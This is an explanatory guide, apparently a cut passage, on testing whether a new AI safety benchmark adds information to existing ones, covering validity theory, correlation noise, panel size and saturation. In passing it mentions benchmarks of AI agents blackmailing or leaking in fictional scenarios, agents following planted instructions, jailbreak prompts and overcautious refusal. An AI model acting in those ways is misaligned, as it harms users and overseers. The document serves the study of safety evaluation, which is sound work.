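# Testing whether a new AI safety benchmark adds information to existing ones

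## What it means for a safety benchmark to add something

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It gives each AI model a numerical score for some property related to harm, such as how often the model refuses to help with a crime or agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Developers usually run several benchmarks before they release a model, and outside researchers use the published scores to compare models. The benchmarks already in use are the existing suite. A new benchmark adds information to the suite if someone who knows a model's scores on the old benchmarks learns something new and useful from its score on the new one.

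A developer might already run three refusal benchmarks, each with a few hundred harmful requests, and score a model by the share it declines. A research group then offers a fourth, with requests in a different style, and reports that it ranks models differently from the other three. Adopting it would require computing time, grading and staff attention at every release. It would also give refusal more weight in any average over the suite, because four benchmarks would measure it instead of three.

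The group's argument depends on the different ranking, which could have several causes. The new requests may elicit a kind of compliance that the old ones don't. They may be so convoluted that weaker models fail to understand them, and the scoring rule counts the confused replies as refusals. Or there may be so few requests that a second run would change the ranking again.

### Capability, overlap and prediction

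The developer has three things to find out, and people often run them together.

*Does the new score differ from general capability?* A model's capability score is a single number that summarises its results on general knowledge and reasoning tests. If the fourth benchmark ranks models almost exactly as the capability score does, or in exactly the reverse order because weak models give confused replies, the developer could have worked out the ranking from the capability scores alone.

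*Does it differ from the existing safety scores?* A benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still duplicate the three refusal benchmarks on the developer's list, because newly worded questions may rank models in the same order.

*Does it improve the prediction of an outcome that someone cares about?* The outcome must be something other than a benchmark score, such as how often paid testers, given an afternoon, get usable help with a crime from the model. Psychologists call the gain in prediction incremental validity, and strictly speaking, only this question is about incremental validity. Answering it requires comparing a regression that predicts the outcome from the old scores alone with one that also includes the new score.

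A benchmark can measure something that capability tests and existing safety benchmarks don't, and still not predict how safely a model behaves. Suppose the fourth benchmark counted how often a model's refusals contain an apology. Models probably differ quite consistently in this, and their ranking might not match any other in the suite. The developer would have a new, repeatable score that is unrelated to whether the model helps criminals.

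### The basic terms

A benchmark's construct is the property its builder wants to measure. If the construct is willingness to refuse harmful requests, the score that stands in for it might be the share of 300 particular requests that a model declines. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between construct and score with GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A model could lose marks for reasons that have little to do with mathematical reasoning, such as formatting a correct answer badly.

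*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends a 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl of how to tell whether a score reflects a construct that no one can observe. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, and researchers validate a measure by checking whether those relations hold. A builder who says that a benchmark measures refusal is therefore also claiming that models that score high on it will tend to score high on other refusal benchmarks, and that skill at algebra alone will not be enough for a high score.

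Philosophers of measurement dispute this account. Denny Borsboom's rival view requires the property to exist in the thing tested and to cause its scores, which Freiesleben thinks is hard to defend for language models. A developer choosing benchmarks doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides would want to see the correlations. Freiesleben also notes that AI researchers have a practical advantage over psychologists, because they can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while human participants will take only a limited number of tests.

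The criterion is the outcome to be predicted. For refusal benchmarks, it could be, for example, the testers' success rate above or the number of confirmed misuse cases per million conversations after release. Another refusal benchmark would be a poor criterion because it may use the same requests or scoring method as the benchmark being tested.

A rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the same models. The usual version, Spearman's, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n models with no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose an old benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a new one ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models each move one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. It would be 0.9 if D and E had kept their places, because one swapped pair changes the correlation a lot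 when there are so few models.

A benchmark builder should hope to find both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same construct, such as two refusal benchmarks that rank models alike. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs, as when a refusal benchmark and a factual accuracy benchmark rank models differently. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced both terms and proposed examining them together in a single table. To fill in the table, a researcher measures at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlates every measure with every other. The example below uses invented numbers for refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken statements). Each construct has one multiple-choice benchmark and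 one benchmark of free-text answers that another AI model grades.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Refusal, free text | Sycophancy, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.88) | | |
| Refusal, free text | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Sycophancy, free text | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | (0.86) |

The bracketed figures on the diagonal are reliabilities, meaning the share of the differences between models that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1. The two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.70 and the two sycophancy benchmarks at 0.65 despite their different formats, which is convergent validity. Refusal and sycophancy correlate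 at only 0.20 to 0.25 when the format also differs, which is discriminant validity.

The remaining two figures, 0.55 and 0.45, come from pairs that share a format but measure different constructs. Both are well above 0.25, so format alone makes some benchmarks agree. Psychologists call this a method effect. If the two figures were above 0.70, the benchmarks would probably be measuring mostly how models handle multiple-choice questions or please a grader. Our developer's three refusal benchmarks may all use one format. If the fourth uses a different format, the developer could mistake that change for a new construct.

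### Where the demand for added prediction comes from

To be worth using, a test should improve predictions as well as agree with some measures and disagree with others. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), trace this requirement to the 1950s. In 1957, Cronbach and Goldine Gleser suggested that a new test for personnel decisions should predict outcomes better than the best procedures already available. Lee Sechrest made this a general requirement in 1963 and named it incremental validity. Sechrest wanted any test for practical use to have convergent and discriminant validity and to improve on predictions from information that assessors collect anyway.

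At a minimum, a new test had to be compared with a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Sechrest's stricter version added simpler and cheaper tests to the list. Beating chance was not enough in either case. The stricter version could rule out our developer's fourth benchmark. Suppose that benchmark improves the prediction of misuse, but only because it tracks general capability and the three old refusal benchmarks do not. The developer already has capability results for every model and could get the same improvement from them at no extra cost.

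Later writers added conditions about cost and context. Jerry Wiggins warned in 1973 that an improvement can be real but too small to justify the cost of the test, and that a result from one setting may not hold in another where the outcome is more or less common. Anne Anastasi wrote that a valid test may improve the prediction of very rare outcomes, but probably by an extremely small amount. This is a problem for AI safety, where the outcomes people most want to predict are often rare.

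Hunsley and Meyer note that new tests seldom face this check against older measures of the same construct. They think the check matters most when someone adds a scale to an inventory that already has many, which is very similar to adding a benchmark to a suite. Without evidence that the new scale provides something the inventory lacked, or improves on what it had, developers could keep recombining items into new scales almost indefinitely.

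One of their examples gives a useful result. The MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, had a scale for psychopathic deviance and later gained one for antisocial practices. Scott Lilienfeld tested whether adding either scale to the other improved prediction of several measures of psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. Adding the new scale improved prediction for most of these measures, and adding the old one improved it for several. Lilienfeld concluded that the two scales overlapped substantially but captured different sides of psychopathy, which is a reason to keep both.

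Psychologists agreed that a new test should add to what existing ones predict long before they acted on that principle. When Howard Garb reviewed clinical assessment in 1984, only 32 studies qualified for his review, and nobody had tested many common instruments for added prediction. Personnel psychology did much better, which Hunsley and Meyer attribute to clearly defined outcomes, such as job success and staff turnover, and to employers' financial interest in predicting them. AI safety so far looks more like clinical assessment, since people disagree about which outcomes to predict and few have recorded them for many models.

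### Grit and conscientiousness

Psychology also has a case of a popular new measure that turned out to overlap heavily with an old one. Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced grit in *Grit* (2007), defining it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Their samples included Ivy League students, West Point cadets and finalists in a national spelling contest. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variance between people in outcomes such as grades and staying on the course. It correlated highly with conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits in the standard description of personality, but the paper reported that grit improved prediction beyond both IQ and conscientiousness.

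Nine years later, *Much ado about grit* (2017, online in 2016), by Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, combined results from 88 independent samples covering 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance. Its correlation with conscientiousness was 0.84, as quoted from the analysis by Schmidt, Lechner and Danner in *New wine in an old bottle?* (2020), so the two measures share about 71% of their variance (0.84 squared). *Beyond standardized measures* (2026), by Schammler, Persike and Weber, summarises the analysis as finding that overall grit explained essentially no variance in academic performance after controlling for conscientiousness.

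The exception was perseverance of effort, which grit questionnaires measure alongside consistency of interest. Perseverance alone explained academic performance beyond what conscientiousness explained. It also predicted high school grades better than the total grit score did, according to Iowa State University (2016), where Credé works, so combining the two parts weakened the prediction. A safety benchmark that reports one overall score could hide a useful subset of items in the same way.

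Schmidt and colleagues then gave 1,244 people the grit questionnaire and a newer personality inventory that splits conscientiousness into organisation, responsibility and productiveness. Perseverance, one of the two parts of grit, was almost indistinguishable from productiveness. The other part, consistency of interest, did seem to capture something that the inventory missed. But both parts of grit correlated with income, education, health and other outcomes in much the same way as the parts of conscientiousness did, in size and direction.

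Perseverance, the part of grit that improved prediction, was hardly new, while the other part looked new but had not improved the prediction of grades. Overlap with existing measures and improvement in prediction therefore need to be tested separately. Whether grit seemed to add anything also depended on what researchers compared it with. Perseverance predicts better than a broad conscientiousness score, but a narrower scale for productiveness appears to measure the same thing. A safety benchmark may likewise look original when compared with a suite's overall average but redundant when compared with one benchmark in that suite.

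This has changed how some researchers handle grit scales, though the scales are still in use. Schammler and colleagues found that grit and self-discipline scores correlated at 0.76 in their study, so they interpreted the two sets of results jointly rather than counting them as independent evidence. A developer with several overlapping refusal benchmarks could do the same.

### What benchmark builders check at present

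Two large reviews show how far current practice is from Sechrest's standard. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded these articles.

- 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measures its construct.
- 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar constructs.
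- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4% comes from a lenient count, which includes articles whose evidence was an argument that the design better reflects what users want. The 35.2% probably also overstates how many builders looked for overlap, because an author can discuss a similar benchmark without running the same models on both and correlating the scores. The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The low figure for statistical tests matters most here, because readers cannot tell a new ranking from a noisy one without an estimate of uncertainty.

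Benchmarks are also likely to overlap because of how people build them. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused at least some data from existing ones, and they recommend that developers who do this report results on the old and new versions side by side. Only 8.1% concerned alignment, the area closest to safety. They single out this group for often targeting constructs with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. Two harmlessness benchmarks may disagree because their builders defined the term differently.

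*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It classed 170 (81%) as tests of risks that the builders had defined in advance, with predetermined triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Shared content and method effects become more likely when most builders test known risks and score them as pass or fail, though these figures do not prove redundancy, since two fixed lists can cover different risks. Only 72 benchmarks (34%) stated which risks they leave out. For the rest, a developer cannot tell from the documentation whether a new benchmark fills a gap in the suite.

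Yu and colleagues also object to treating refusal rates as though they measured harm in the world. Their proposed correction multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are among real users. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, they list a refusal rate of 0.978 for self-harm and 0.848 for sexual content. Requests about self-harm make up 0.05% of real queries in their data, and sexual requests 5.93%. The formula then gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and about one unrefused sexual request in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

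The two refusal rates look similar, but the implied exposure differs by a factor of about 800. Even this corrected number counts replies, not injuries, so it would be only a rough criterion. Still, it shows why a benchmark's pass rate cannot be used as a measure of the outcome.

### Low correlation and noise

A new benchmark needs a fairly low correlation with the existing suite to add much. If the old scores already reproduce the new one almost perfectly, the new score can do little to improve a prediction. Builders therefore like to report low correlations, as the research group with the fourth refusal benchmark did. But noise also lowers correlations, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures a new dimension of safety. Scores assigned by coin toss, for example, would on average be uncorrelated with the existing ones.

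A short calculation separates the two cases. Take the new benchmark's reliability and subtract R², the share of the variance in its scores that the existing scores explain. With a single suite average for comparison, R² is the square of the ordinary linear correlation. The difference is the share of the new score that is both repeatable and absent from the suite, provided that the new benchmark's random errors are unrelated to the old scores. Here are three possible versions of the fourth benchmark:

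| Correlation with the suite average | Reliability | Repeatable and new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |

The two versions with a correlation of 0.50 would look equally original in a published table, but in one about two thirds of the score is repeatable and new, while in the other almost everything the suite fails to explain is noise. The version with a correlation of 0.95 could still help if the criterion depended on exactly the remaining 2%, but a study of a few dozen models would have little chance of detecting this. Even a repeatable, new share of 0.65 only makes it possible for a benchmark to add something useful, since the apology counter might have a share that large.

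Noise in the old benchmarks causes a different error in tests of prediction. Suppose the three refusal benchmarks measure refusal imprecisely and the fourth measures the same construct, also imprecisely. Controlling for the old scores removes only part of the influence of refusal, and the new score captures some of what remains. The new score then improves the prediction without measuring anything new, just as a second reading from an imprecise thermometer improves on the first. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated this situation in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. The usual regression methods often indicated that a measure made a distinct contribution when it did not, and in some conditions the error rate approached 100%. Large samples made the problem worse. A developer in this position has a somewhat better measurement of refusal, which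 may be useful, but adding items to one of the old benchmarks might have achieved the same improvement with less work.

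## Stating the claim and choosing the benchmarks and models to compare

A research group that scores its new benchmark before choosing the comparisons can make it look original. It can leave out an older benchmark that is too similar, run a few models that happen to rank differently on the new and older benchmarks, or decide afterwards that a correlation of 0.7 is low. Before computing any scores, the group should write down its claim, the existing benchmarks and models it will use, and the result that would count as redundancy.

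### The claim

Suppose every harmful request in our developer's fourth refusal benchmark is framed as fiction. For example, a novelist asks exactly how a character would forge a passport. The claim that the benchmark "measures refusal" would fit the three old benchmarks just as well. A more useful claim is that the new benchmark measures whether a model still declines a harmful request presented as a scene in a novel, and that we can't tell this from how the model responds to direct requests. This claim is worth testing because it could be false.

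Few benchmark builders are this specific. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. The builders' descriptions varied so much that the researchers had to group the benchmarks under their own broad labels, such as refusal or bias. They ask builders to document the scope and boundaries of the concept each benchmark is meant to measure. Without that documentation, nobody can tell whether a weak correlation between two refusal benchmarks comes from bad measurement or from different ideas of refusal.

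The claim should also name the score, because one set of answers can yield several scores. In R-Judge, a model reads stored records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across the same 18 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.02 when R-Judge was scored by specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. It was −0.29 with R-Judge's official score, F1, which combines how completely and how accurately a model flags unsafe records. A group that chose the score after seeing both results could report either no relation or a mild trade-off.

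### The closest rivals

The existing benchmark most similar to a new one may be outside the developer's suite. None of the three old refusal benchmarks uses fiction, but other researchers have published jailbreak tests that rely on role play. If the group compares its benchmark only with the developer's three, it may find a low correlation and conclude that the benchmark measures something new, even though a role-play test would have ranked the models almost identically.

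Adding another old benchmark to a regression on the same models can never lower R². The share of the new score that the old benchmarks leave unexplained, 1 − R², therefore stays the same or falls as the comparison set grows, and it is misleadingly high when the set omits a near-duplicate of the new benchmark. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, reports this share for each benchmark as its "uniqueness". It also lists the three other benchmarks that contribute most to the prediction, so readers can see which ones the figure depends on and notice if an obvious one is missing.

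*BenchScope* (2026) reports that two of the six capability benchmarks on a public leaderboard were near-duplicates. MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, had a rank correlation of 0.96. The study also estimated that the six benchmarks together provide 1.66 independent signals. Removing MMLU-Pro changed that number by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30. Comparing MMLU-Pro with IFEval alone would not have shown how little MMLU-Pro added to the full set.

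As the grit case suggested, comparing a new benchmark with only the suite's average can also miss a duplicate. Suppose five old benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other, and a new one is an exact copy of one of them. The new benchmark's correlation with the average of the five is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. The group should therefore report the correlation with each closely related benchmark as well as with the average.

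To find benchmarks to compare, Desai and colleagues started from a published review of safety benchmarks and a large existing evaluation suite. They copied out the phrase each benchmark's builders used to say what it measures, then grouped benchmarks with similar phrases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for AI agents. A chatbot can help with the search, but someone has to check its suggestions. In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation*, the psychologists Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for 32 established scales to compare with a new questionnaire. Most suggestions were useful, but eight had some fault, and two of the scales did not seem to exist.

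The comparison set also needs benchmarks that should rank models differently from the new one. At least one of these should share its format but measure a different construct, so that a method effect can be detected. The set should not be too large for the number of models. With n models, k unrelated old benchmarks will still explain k/(n − 1) of the new benchmark's variance on average, because the regression fits noise. For six unrelated benchmarks and 12 models, R² averages about 0.55. A group with few models should pick a few close rivals in advance or measure R² on models held out of the regression.

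### Expected correlations and the redundancy line

Before analyzing their data, some psychologists write down a number for every correlation they expect. Austin and colleagues describe a questionnaire on truthful communication whose developers predicted its correlations with 32 other scales. They expected 0.58 with honesty, 0.10 with openness and −0.48 with a scale for habitual bullshitting, and found 0.61, 0.00 and −0.45. More commonly, researchers compute the correlations, "eyeball" them and declare that they fit expectations, which may not have existed before the analysis. If someone expected only a "moderate" correlation, nobody can say afterwards whether 0.25 is too weak to count.

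Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, a page covering 17 benchmarks, gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between two capability benchmarks is therefore ordinary. Safety benchmarks correlate less. Desai and colleagues often found weak correlations even between safety benchmarks with the same label, so a low correlation between two of them is less remarkable than it looks.

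For the fourth refusal benchmark, the written predictions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Compared with | Expected correlation | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak test, the closest rival | 0.6 | 0.8 or more: redundant |
| Each of the three old refusal benchmarks | 0.5 | 0.8 or more: redundant; below 0.2: perhaps not refusal at all |
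| Test of answering harmless requests | −0.3 | −0.8 or lower: mostly detects models that refuse everything |
| Capability score | 0.2 | 0.8 or more in size: available from capability results |

The 0.8 threshold is a judgement, and it has to be a correlation that the benchmarks being compared could reach. Two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.7 would correlate at only about 0.7 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so noisy benchmarks need a lower threshold.

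The group should compare the whole confidence interval with the 0.8 threshold. If the 95% interval for a correlation lies entirely below 0.8, the new benchmark is unlikely to be redundant with that rival. If the interval contains 0.8, there are too few models to decide, and the group should report that the question remains open.

### How many models

The panel is the set of models that the group runs on every benchmark in the comparison. Its size determines the width of the interval, which Fisher's transformation gives for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r between independent models:

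1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For r = 0.5, z is 0.549.
2. Compute the standard error, 1/√(n − 3). For 12 models it is 1/3.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. For 12 models the limits are −0.104 and 1.203.
4. Convert both limits back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives −0.10 and 0.83.

| Independent models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
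| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

If two benchmarks have an observed correlation of 0.5 across 12 models, they could be unrelated or redundant. Bringing the upper confidence limit below 0.8 takes at least 16 models at that correlation, and 75 if the observed correlation is 0.7. Rank correlations need slightly more models.

A lack of agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence when the panel of models is small. Li and colleagues found no evidence that agent-safety benchmarks rank models alike (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the check covered only 12 models and four benchmarks, according to Wang and colleagues, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement between some pairs of benchmarks.

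### The seven-model trade-off

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across 18 models. On the first seven of these, the correlation had been −0.64. They had read this as a trade-off, because models that declined harmful tasks seemed to be worse at recognising harmless records. A plausible reason was that an overcautious model might flag harmless records as dangerous.

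A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the correlation was. For a correlation of −0.64 on seven models, Fisher's formula gives an interval of about −0.94 to 0.22, which already includes 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as would be expected by chance if the two rankings were unrelated. Noise within the benchmarks probably wasn't the cause, since resampling the test items barely changed either ranking.

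In the same study, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The nine-model result would have suggested that specificity mostly measured capability. A confidence interval would not have helped much, because for 0.85 on nine models it runs from about 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16. The formula for the interval assumes that the models are independent and randomly chosen, and the first nine models a group happens to run are unlikely to be either.

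### Models from the same developer

Models from one developer tend to share training data, base models and safety training, so a second model from that developer provides less new evidence than a model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for those with the same base architecture. *PhyloLM* (2024) inferred a family tree of models from their outputs and found that relatedness predicted about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores.

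Both studies used capability tests, but safety scores also cluster by developer. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in one safety outcome and 57% in another to differences between seven developers. In the worst case, where all models from a developer behave identically, 18 models from eight developers provide only as much information as eight independent models. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would then run from −0.32 to 0.89, instead of from 0.04 to 0.78.

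A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and recompute the correlation. Wang and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions an attacker planted in material it reads.

| Pair of benchmarks | All models | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 0.30 (21 models) | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 0.02 (18 models) | −0.22 to 0.39 |
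| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 (19 models) | −0.51 to −0.23 |

So the later figure of 0.02 is also uncertain. The trade-off seen across seven models does not appear across the 18 models, but this does not establish that R-Judge and AgentHarm are unrelated.

The other check is to resample developers. From a panel with eight developers, the group draws eight at random with repeats allowed, takes all the models from each one drawn, and recomputes the correlation. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Wang and colleagues used this method on the capability-adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, and obtained an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The formula that assumes models are independent would have given about 0.38 to 0.89.

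With so few developers, the resampled interval is rough, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a description of their panel. The interval also depends on which groups are resampled. Desai and colleagues resampled model families instead of developers. Their 53 models fell into 31 families, with Llama 2 and Llama 3 counted separately although Meta made both. This probably understates the uncertainty if a company reuses its safety training from one family to the next. Neither grouping accounts for links between companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

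The mix of developers can even determine the sign of a correlation. Wang and colleagues compared models' capability with how reliably they avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.59 among eight OpenAI models and −0.90 among five Qwen models from Alibaba. These groups are tiny, but a panel dominated by one company would suggest the opposite conclusion from a panel dominated by the other. If a study can include only 20 models, choosing two from each of ten developers is much better than choosing ten from each of two.

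### Range of ability and model generation

Correlations between benchmarks tend to be high when the panel runs from very weak to very strong models, because strong models do better on most things, and low when the models are similar. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across all models. If the group selects models with half the usual spread on one benchmark, the expected correlation falls to about 0.55 (assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter), which makes one benchmark look more original even though neither has changed.

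The models' overall level of ability also matters, in addition to its spread. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, studied models that handle images as well as text. They measured how strongly scores on the different skills in one benchmark correlated among its 50 best models and among its 50 worst. Most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 among the worst models, and the correlations were noticeably lower among the best. They attribute this to weak models improving at everything together as their basic abilities grow, whereas strong models already have those abilities and differ in more specific ways. They advise against including models that do badly at everything.

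The right range of models for testing a safety benchmark depends on the decision. A developer choosing between several strong models needs to know whether the new score separates models at that level, which a correlation across all sizes doesn't show. The group should report correlations both across all sizes and among models at the relevant level. An overlap between benchmarks is much more convincing if it holds in both ranges. For example, *BenchScope* found that the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups it tested.

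Correlations can also change as new models appear. On 21 models from 2024–25, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good conduct in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Partway through adding newer models, they predicted in writing that the correlation for the whole panel would be between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The correlation on all 40 models was −0.16, within the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22, which includes −0.44. The relation may have weakened with newer models, or the first panel may have been unusual. Desai and colleagues got more stable results when they split their models at October 2024 and repeated their analyses on each half. Their main findings held in both, perhaps because these were averages over many pairs of benchmarks.

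A group with little money can start from the data that Desai and colleagues released, which include item-level results for all 53 models, and run its own benchmark on a subset of these models plus some current ones. It should be careful about combining scores from different sources. On four benchmarks sensitive to answer format, Desai and colleagues' rankings of three models had an average correlation of only 0.25 with published rankings of the same models, probably because the prompts differed.

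### BenchBench and the choice of agreement measure

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how such choices change the verdict. It covered more than 40 benchmarks, nearly all capability tests that are now old, and came with a software package called BenchBench. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

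The choice of reference benchmark greatly affected the measured agreement. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had an agreement of 0.82 with the human-voted Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, although all three supposedly measure similar abilities. The choice of models mattered just as much. Agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. It was also lower for sets of models with neighbouring ranks than for random sets of the same size.

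The result also depends on the agreement measure. Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same pairs of benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues fitted the line Pearson = 0.86 × tau + 0.21, so a tau of 0.70 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. With a redundancy threshold of 0.8, the same benchmark could therefore count as new under tau and redundant under Pearson, so the written plan has to name both the measure and the threshold.

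Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, sampling at least ten models at random, and reporting agreement over both narrow and wide ranges of model ability. These steps and their method for setting the threshold together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Ten models are too few to establish that a benchmark adds information, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from −0.19 to 0.86.

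Their threshold is also relative. They measure how well many benchmarks agree with the same reference, and count a new benchmark as agreeing if its score is no more than one standard deviation below the mean. This works when most benchmarks agree with the reference fairly well. But if refusal benchmarks agreed with their reference at 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a new benchmark with zero correlation would pass. For safety benchmarks, a fixed threshold chosen in advance is easier to defend.

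## Checking that the new score separates models reliably

A faulty benchmark can seem to add more new information than a sound one, because its ranking will probably disagree with those of the existing benchmarks. Faults include giving nearly every model the same result, rewarding a model for answering everything the same way, and producing scores that change from run to run. The research group should check both the new and old benchmarks for these faults before computing any correlation, since a fault in either lowers the agreement.

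### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score near the top. The small remaining differences come from a few items and often from chance, so the ranking correlates weakly with every other ranking.

HELM Safety, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, has four datasets that plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models. On three of the datasets (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, still separated the models, and it seems to mix several behaviours. A reply passed only if two AI graders both gave it full marks, so a looser pass mark would have raised the rates further. If a new refusal benchmark correlates at 0.3 with SimpleSafetyTests on such models,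 that is therefore very weak evidence that the new benchmark adds information. The three datasets with high pass rates might still separate weaker models.

When many models tie for the top score on a test, its correlation with other benchmarks can understate how closely they agree. In a jailbreak test run by Wang and colleagues with a single role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models tied for first place by refusing every request. After adjustment for capability, the test correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model with the maximum score, and the correlation rose to 0.72. Some of the rise may come from the extra data and the different prompts.

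For each of their 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues subtracted the median model's score from the top model's and divided the difference by the range of possible scores. They dropped any benchmark with a result below 0.05. This removed four, including the reading test BoolQ and DecodingTrust's test of stereotypes.

The rule does not account for the number of items. If the top model scores 0.97 and the median model 0.92, the gap is about five standard errors on 1,000 items but only 1.6 on 100 items, where chance could easily produce it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, Δ, with its standard error, SE. The paper's index, exp(−(Δ/SE)²), approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. The paper reports that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated.

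To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items, n, with √n when they compute the standard error. For a 400-item benchmark with scores of 0.98 and 0.95, the index is 0.76 with √n, which they class as high saturation, and below 0.01 with n, which they class as very low. Because the index depends so heavily on this choice, it is better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than as a pass mark. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models tie at a low score and better models may separate later. Until then, a stagnant benchmark is no more useful for ranking the top models than a saturated one.

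### Scores that reward a constant answer

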